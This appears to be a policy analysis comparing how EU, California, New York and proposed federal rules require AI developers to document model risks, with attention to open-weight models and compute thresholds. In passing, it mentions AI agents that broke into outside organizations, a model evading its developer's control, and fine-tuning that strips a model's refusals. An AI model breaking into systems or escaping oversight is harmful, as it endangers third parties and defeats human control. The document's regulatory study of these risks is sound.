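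There is little evidence yet on whether STREAM changes what developers write. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares three reports on frontier models from spring 2025 with the standard. Those reports predate STREAM, so the comparison provides a baseline for measuring later improvement but can't show whether anyone has adopted the standard.

### Are the objections to disclosure right?

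The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in 2011 that mandatory disclosures often fail to inform the people they are meant to help. According to Chae and colleagues, such disclosures can also cost too much, crowd out more useful information and widen the gap between more and less educated readers. They respond that these objections mostly concern consumers, while people who read model cards are more technically skilled.

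This is only partly convincing. An engineer at a large company may study a model card carefully, but anyone can download an open-weight model, and most of the models on Hugging Face come from individuals. The Safety Card also has more than a hundred boxes, although its designers warn against overwhelming readers.

Disclosure can help people who never read it. When the US agency CAISI reran DeepSeek's science test, everyone who saw the result benefited from the details DeepSeek had published. Model cards could therefore start with a short summary for ordinary users, followed by the test details for specialists.

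Another objection is that developers will describe their own models too favorably. Chae and colleagues accept this but argue that selective disclosure becomes harder if the card, licence and acceptable use policy all have to agree. This argument is weak because the developer chooses all three and can make them consistent without making them accurate. Their suggestion of outside audits and independent tests is much stronger, but it works best when the card gives enough detail to check. If the card omits the prompts, for example, auditors and testers will find it harder to check and correct a flattering result.

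Forms can also encourage box-ticking, or what some researchers call safetywashing, which looks like safety work but has little effect on safety. Reuel and colleagues warn that publicizing gaps, as their own work does, could lead to superficial compliance, and that new requirements could fall hardest on small developers. Chae and colleagues respond that disclosure should focus on real safety outcomes and say they designed their template with this in mind.

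Their template does ask for known failures and warns developers against copying a parent model's card. But Hugging Face's thousands of untouched placeholders are good evidence for the concern, and ticking a box takes even less effort than writing a generic sentence. A form that required a test result, such as 20 failures in 400 requests from a named public test set, would be harder to complete without testing. Developers could still invent the numbers, but anyone with the weights could try to reproduce them.

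## What do the European Union's forms ask for, and which models are exempt?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document their general-purpose models, but most of the documentation goes to regulators and business customers rather than the public. Developers of many open-weight models don't have to write this documentation, because the Act exempts models with a free and open-source licence. Developers have to report safety tests and results only for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities at the level of the most advanced models.

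A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A language model with 8 billion parameters would reach that figure with about 2 trillion tokens of training text. Most small classifiers on Hugging Face are therefore outside these rules. Offering weights for download in the EU counts as placing a model on the market, even if the developer is in California or Hangzhou.

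*Article 53*, the European Commission's online text of the relevant part of the Act, lists four basic duties for developers. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that want to build the model into their own products, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Only the summary has to be public.

### The Model Documentation Form

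In July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Developers who sign the Code can use its *Model Documentation Form* to meet the first two duties. Boxes beside each field show whether the answer is for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), national authorities or downstream providers (the companies that build on the model).

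Downstream providers automatically receive the model's name and versions, its intended uses, the hardware and software it needs, and the types of training data. Only regulators can get the developer's account of how it trained the model and why it made its main design choices. To get this, the AI Office has to ask for particular fields, explain why it needs them and keep the answers confidential.

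Developers do not have to publish their answers to the form. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the Code, they must publish contact details for requesting the documentation, but the Code only encourages them to consider publishing the answers.

Some fields require exact answers. For example, the AI Office can ask for the computing power and energy used in training to two significant figures. The fields about risk allow much looser answers.

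| Field | Who can receive it | What the developer provides | Is a general sentence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Regulators and downstream providers | A link or copy, or a statement that there isn't one | Yes, if there is no policy |
| Intended uses | Regulators and downstream providers | Either the intended uses or the forbidden ones, in about 200 words | Yes |
| Suitable AI systems | Regulators and downstream providers | The kinds of product the model should or shouldn't be part of | Yes |
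| Data curation | Regulators and downstream providers | A general description of cleaning and filtering | Yes |
| Unsuitable data sources | Regulators only | Any methods for detecting illegal content, child sexual abuse material, unlawful use of personal data and similar problems | It must describe the methods, but not how well they worked |
| Bias in the training data | Regulators only | Any methods for addressing identifiable biases | It must describe the methods, but not how well they worked |

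None of these fields requires a named safety test or a result, and the form has no field for a refusal rate or a known failure. The two most demanding risk fields concern the training data, not the model's behavior. A developer could write that it "used automated filters to remove illegal content" without giving the amount removed or the error rate. The AI Office could ask for more detail, but a downstream provider wouldn't receive this statement.

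This is a little surprising, because Article 53 says the technical documentation must include the results of the model's evaluation. It also says downstream providers must get a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". But the form follows the Act's detailed lists of required information, which are in two annexes. The list for regulators, in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, includes evaluation results and red-teaming only for models with systemic risk. The list for downstream providers, in its *Annex XII*, has no entry for limitations or test results.

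Downstream providers can partly fill this gap by asking the developer questions. Developers who have signed the Code must normally reply within 14 days if the provider needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but they have no such duty to private users. For example, a company planning to send customer emails with Heron-8B, the imaginary model described earlier, could ask how often the model writes phishing messages.

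### The exemption for open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts developers from writing documentation for regulators and downstream providers if their model meets two conditions. Its licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute it, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. The Commission adds that the developer must not charge for the model. Exempt developers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

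The Commission reasons that open-source models support research and are already transparent. The transparency claim is only partly right, because the weights don't show which tests the developer ran. Neither condition for the exemption requires a risk statement. Chae and colleagues point out that developers can often provide the required information on architecture and usage in a model card, so a model whose card has no risk section could still qualify.

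Models released under the permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences should meet the exemption's licence condition. Llama's licence is less certain to meet it because of its acceptable use policy. The licence field of the Model Documentation Form distinguishes free and open-source licences from "less permissive" ones that restrict use, for example for ethical reasons. If regulators apply the same distinction to the exemption, a developer could avoid the paperwork by dropping its list of forbidden uses.

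In Chae and colleagues' sample of the 500 most downloaded models, about 61% had a permissive licence, and about 18% had a custom licence with an acceptable use policy. These figures aren't estimates of how many models are exempt, because some of the 500 are too small or specialized to count as general-purpose.

Most derivative models are exempt for a different reason. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model counts as a provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so it doesn't make someone a provider. Anyone who does pass the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data.

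### Working out the threshold

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Transparency is a weaker reason to exempt them, because people can inspect a model thoroughly and still use it in an attack. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, and so may pose systemic risk.

The usual estimate of training operations is

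operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count.

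| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dense model with 32 billion parameters | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 7 × 10^24 | Below |
| An invented mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters | 30 billion | 30 trillion | 5 × 10^24 | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost four times as high |

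A dense model trained on 36 trillion tokens would cross the threshold at about 46 billion parameters. The formula covers only the main training run, but the Act counts cumulative computing power. A model slightly below the threshold could therefore cross it through later training, such as reinforcement learning.

Training compute is a rough guide to a model's capability, which also depends on how efficiently the developer uses that compute. A team with better training methods can produce a highly capable model with fewer than 10^25 operations, and distillation can pass on some of a larger model's abilities with little compute. If such a model is released under an MIT licence, its developer might not have to provide regulators with any safety tests. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, is far above that threshold, even though smaller models have since surpassed it.

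The Act has remedies for both problems. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But someone has to notice and assess the model first, and by then people may have downloaded it thousands of times. Developers above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. They can argue that their model isn't among the most advanced, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

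The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety rules are also unhappy with the threshold, and recommend raising it or adding measures of capability. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold.

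### The Safety and Security Model Report

Developers who sign the Code's safety chapter must give the AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. This report is much closer to a checkable account than the Model Documentation Form. In it, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin it allowed and what could make that judgment wrong.

For every evaluation relevant to systemic risk, the developer provides the results and describes the tasks, the scoring and how it drew out the model's full capabilities. It also includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs. These samples are useful because the AI Office can check whether the questions were realistic and whether the grader was too lenient. It can ask for more if five aren't enough.

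The report must also describe all safety mitigations and their limitations, and compare the risk with and without the mitigations. It includes the system prompt and the topics the developer wants the model to refuse. Independent external evaluators must normally also test the model, and the developer attaches or links to their reports where confidentiality permits.

Every developer must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek's December policy covers nearly the same four. Developers must also consider other risks, such as discrimination and privacy, but need to fully analyse only those they judge to be systemic. A Model Report could therefore contain excellent tests for biological weapons risk and nothing on discrimination. The Code also allows overall risk estimates to be ratings, such as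 "moderate", instead of numbers.

The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. Developers acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days late if they first provide an interim report with their reasons for proceeding. The delay is riskier for open-weight models than for closed ones, because people may already have downloaded the weights when a regulator finds a serious fault.

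### How the Code treats open weights

The Code has no separate report for open-weight models, but several of its rules affect them. Safety mitigations must be robust enough for the way the developer releases the model, and the Code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of what they should withstand. It also lists staged access, such as not publishing the weights at first, as a possible mitigation.

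Developers must test whether their mitigations work, again with fine-tuning attacks as an example. How thorough the tests must be depends on how much the developer's safety case relies on the mitigations. A developer who argues that its model is safe because it refuses dangerous requests should therefore run a modified-copy test. A developer who argues instead that the model lacks dangerous capabilities has to try to draw them out at least as well as a realistic attacker could. An attacker can retrain an open-weight model, so its developer would need a study like OpenAI's of gpt-oss.

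The Code also limits how far developers can justify a release by comparing a model with its rivals. A developer can do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. But the reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out or have gone through a full risk assessment. The developer also needs enough information about the reference model to carry out such an assessment, and another company's published weights may not provide it. Thinking Machines' statement that Inkling was "in line with other open-weight models" would not be enough to justify less testing. The rule still allows "minor increases" in capability, which could add up over several releases.

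Some duties are lighter for open-weight models. Developers must protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them, and are exempt from this duty if a more capable model can already be downloaded.

### What the public would see

Developers have to publish only a summary of their Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and mitigations, and developers can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

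The Code doesn't require a fuller summary when the weights are open, and a developer could comply with one general paragraph. The AI Office would then have the scores and sample answers, but users would get something like today's vague model cards.

### Incident reports

Signatories must also report serious incidents involving their models with systemic risk. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The initial report names the model and describes the harm and the events that led to it. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, adds an analysis of the cause, including any safeguards that failed.

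These reports could link a harm to a particular model, which public incident databases usually don't do. But they go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, rather than to the public. The deadlines also start only when the developer learns that its model was involved, and an open-weight developer may never learn that a gang used its model for fraud. The Code suggests monitoring public forums, software repositories and known malware, which should help in some cases.

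### The position in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

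The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission had proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. The Commission's text of Article 53, current to 27 July 2026, shows no changes to the documentation duties or the open-source exemption.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some requests concerned safety, while others concerned copyright and transparency and were aimed especially at companies that hadn't published training summaries. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents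 that broke into outside organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office reportedly found insufficient.

Understaffing will make enforcement difficult. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit has 36 staff, while the experts who drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recalling an open-weight model could remove the official download page but not the copies on people's computers.

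The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including the open-weight model developers Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, NVIDIA, Thinking Machines and Z.ai are not on the list. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation.

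Companies that haven't signed the Code must still obey the Act, but they can propose their own way of complying, and the Commission will have to decide whether it is good enough. The Act requires them to evaluate any model with systemic risk, carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. Details such as the five random samples appear only in the Code.

The Commission's page for the Code provides a blank Model Documentation Form but no completed forms or Model Reports. It is unclear whether any developer has published either elsewhere. DeepSeek's public PDF for V4 covers many of the form's topics, so the company may have written it with the form in mind. The PDF contains no safety test results, which the form does not require.

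## What do rules in the United States, China and elsewhere ask for?

California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a report with each release, and neither law exempts open-weight models. But the reports can be very general, and probably few open-weight models are large enough to need one. Congress was considering three stronger bills in December 2026. China and South Korea also have rules, and the OECD runs a voluntary reporting scheme, but this comparison covers only American and European texts.

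### California's transparency report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It is much narrower than SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 takes a "very light-touch" approach that relies on transparency to keep developers accountable.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer does after the main training run. Some duties apply to every developer of such a model, and others only to large developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

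| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Yes | Yes | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | No | Yes | The public |
| Framework explaining how the company manages catastrophic risks | No | Yes | The public |
| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months | No | Yes | California's Office of Emergency Services |
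| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these requires the developer to test the model or report known failures. A startup with $400 million in revenue could therefore publish a frontier model's weights without naming any hazards.

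The item on restrictions might make some obscure policies easier to find, such as the usage policy that Alibaba's Qwen cards don't mention. If a Qwen model crossed the threshold, Alibaba would have to list any restrictions that apply generally. But a developer could have little legal power to enforce the restrictions it lists. Chae and colleagues argue that the Apache 2.0 licence, which covers most Qwen models, grants rights too broad to allow limits on use. They add that US courts have generally been skeptical of terms that a website merely links to.

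### How specific do the risk summaries have to be?

Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took under their framework. The law doesn't define a summary. It encourages developers to follow industry best practice in these disclosures but doesn't require it. The following invented passage might be enough:

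> We assessed whether the model could give expert-level help with biological weapons. An outside evaluator reviewed our work. We found the risk was within our framework's limits, and we strengthened the model's safeguards before release.

The passage names a hazard, but it would score only about 1 on the 0-to-3 scale that Reuel and colleagues used. A reader can't tell what the test was, what the model scored or who ran the evaluation.

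The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves a great deal out. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
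- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft or extortion, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Bias, privacy leaks and encouragement of self-harm therefore don't count. A cyberattack doesn't count either if a human directs the model at every step, however much damage it does. The gap is strange for open-weight models, because a criminal who runs a private copy is quite likely to supervise it.

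The definition is stricter about comparisons with rival models. It excludes the risk from information that is already publicly available in similar form, but only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because someone else's downloadable model gives the same answers. Developers that rely on such comparisons, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines have, could still argue separately that one more model doesn't contribute materially to the risk.

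SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban isn't limited to the transparency report, so it should also apply to a blog post or a Hugging Face card. It makes specific statements more trustworthy, since a developer that invents a refusal rate is breaking the law. It could also encourage vagueness, because "within the limits in our framework" is much harder to prove false than "95%". The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

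SB 53 lets developers redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The STREAM reporting standard recommends that when developers redact dangerous details, an independent body read the full version and confirm that the redactions are justified, but SB 53 doesn't require this.

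Developers must publish the report before or when they release the model, so people can read it before downloading the model. DeepSeek published its safety results for R1 months after the weights. The report can be part of a model card or system card, but it must be on the developer's own website, so someone who finds the model on Hugging Face may never see it.

### How SB 53 applies to open weights

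SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing the weights clearly fits this definition. A permissive licence doesn't remove any of the law's duties, whereas it can remove some in the EU.

The word "modification" could matter a good deal, because if a developer deploys a model for people to modify, the foreseeable risks arguably include what people will do with retrained copies. A careful developer would therefore test a modified copy, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. But the law doesn't mention such a test, and a developer could assess only the original model and still have an assessment to summarize.

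The incident-reporting rules fit open-weight models badly. One type of critical safety incident is unauthorized access to, or modification of, the weights that results in death or injury. But a developer that publishes weights under an MIT licence authorizes everyone to modify them, so this part of the definition probably wouldn't apply if someone removed the model's refusals and a person died as a result. The developer would still have to report a death caused by loss of control of the model, or catastrophic harm, but not ordinary fraud or a deepfake scam.

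Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too, which could help with open-weight models because the developer often can't see how people use them. The reporting form must have fields for the date of the event, a short description, why it qualifies as an incident, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require fields for the model's name or version, though a sensible form would include both.

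These reports won't help researchers much in linking incidents to model cards, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymized totals, starting in January 2027.

Most people who alter an open-weight model will have no duties under SB 53. To be a frontier developer, a person must themselves have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and fine-tuning a frontier model for an afternoon doesn't take that much. The law also doesn't mention the computing power used to train a model whose outputs someone else uses for distillation, so the developer of a small distilled model may have nothing to report.

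### Has any open-weight release produced a report?

It is unclear whether any open-weight release has led to a transparency report under SB 53. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, before the law took effect, and many later models are probably too small to fall under it.

Llama 3.1 405B reached a little over a third of the threshold by the usual estimate, which counts only the main training run. A dense model trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 460 billion parameters to reach it. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 30 billion parameters per token and is trained on 30 trillion tokens would reach about 5% of it.

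Later training could bring some models above the threshold at which the law requires a report, but outsiders often can't tell because they don't know how much of that training the developer did. If a developer releases a model without a report, outsiders may not know whether the law required one.

California's legislature anticipated some of these problems, acknowledging in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks that require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, taking into account the views of the open-source community and whether people other than the developer could verify which models the law covers. Requiring developers to publish the total number of operations used in training would easily solve the verification problem.

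### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed a rewritten version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

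The official text from the New York State Senate copies most of SB 53 almost word for word. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same contents for the transparency report, and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and deployment. Publishing weights therefore counts as deployment in New York too. The main exemption is for academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities.

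California requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" subjects such as risk thresholds and mitigations, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. New York's slightly different wording could lead to better frameworks, but it doesn't apply to the summaries of results for each model.

New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They are exempt from New York's public records law, and the first anonymized totals are due in 2028.

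DWT points out that New York's department has broad power to make rules under the act, which California's agency lacks. This may be the most important difference. If the department required summaries of results to include details such as the name and score of each test, developers would have to write much more specific reports. It's uncertain whether the department will do this, or whether a court would accept that its power extends that far.

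Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and the people officials can contact, but contains nothing about the model's risks.

The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but the penalty section mentions only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't provide for these fines if they fail to do so.

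### Do the state laws reach Chinese developers?

Neither state defines a frontier developer by nationality. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which would seem to include a downloaded copy running on a computer in Manhattan. Alibaba has far more than $500 million in revenue, so it would have to produce the full set of documents for any open-weight model above the compute threshold. A Chinese startup with little revenue would have to produce only the basic report.

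Enforcing this would be difficult. A state can sue a company in Hangzhou, but it may struggle to collect a fine if the company has no offices or assets in the United States. In the meantime, people could keep downloading the model.

For now, the voluntary policy of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, may lead to more testing than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The policy calls for tests of every model intended for open release, whatever its size, while the two laws leave the choice of tests to the developer.

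### What the bills in Congress would add

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would go further than the state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill, announced on 23 July in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version would have required model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size. Its sponsors wanted national standards instead of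 rules that differ by state. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It relies on independent organizations to verify developers' work.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as introduced on 3 December, would also use independent verifiers, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They would presumably have to show the regulator evidence that the model is safe, though the public might see little of it.

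The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, which is still a draft, want to require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Officials could then see the prompts, the scores and the tests that went badly, which would tell them much more than a summary. But most of the measures would not start for 18 months, and several generations of open-weight models could come out in that time.

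Neither the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills mentions open weights. The omission matters because an order to halt a model can't stop people from using copies they have already downloaded. Testing or approval before release is therefore the main chance to prevent harm from open-weight models.

Under the SAFE AI Act, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If this includes the actions of copies that strangers have retrained, developers would have a strong reason to run modified-copy tests, and perhaps to stop publishing weights. If it doesn't, they could avoid much of the liability by publishing weights.

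The federal government already intervenes in releases without such a law. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, says that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". Developers can't easily write a useful risk report for a regulator that hasn't stated its criteria, and outsiders can't judge whether a blocked model was more dangerous than one that was released.

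President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT says California's and New York's could be prime targets.

### Public summaries or private details

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, despite political disputes, that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. ARI counted three states with laws requiring this by August 2026. A framework explains how a company intends to manage risk across its models, but someone choosing between two downloadable models needs the results for each one. The American laws and the European forms differ most in what they require on these model-level results.

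The state laws require developers to publish their reports but allow those reports to be vague. The EU's Code of Practice requires detailed test results in a Model Report, but that report goes to regulators. A company that has signed the Code and releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would already have the details that its American report could leave out. Publishing the harmless ones, such as the names of the tests and the number of questions, would take very little extra work.

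The table compares what the forms require, leaving out the three federal bills because their terms may still change.

| Form | Named hazard | Named test | Numerical result | Modified-copy test | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: basic transparency report | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| California and New York: large developers' report | Yes, but only catastrophic risks | No | No, a summary is enough | No | Yes, apart from redactions |
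| California and New York: incident report | The harm that occurred | No | No | No | Only anonymized totals |
| EU: Model Documentation Form | Only for problems in the training data | No | No | No | No, unless the developer chooses to publish it |
| EU: Safety and Security Model Report | Yes | Yes | Yes for tests, but the overall risk can be a rating | Yes, if the safety case depends on safeguards that fine-tuning could remove | A summary at most |
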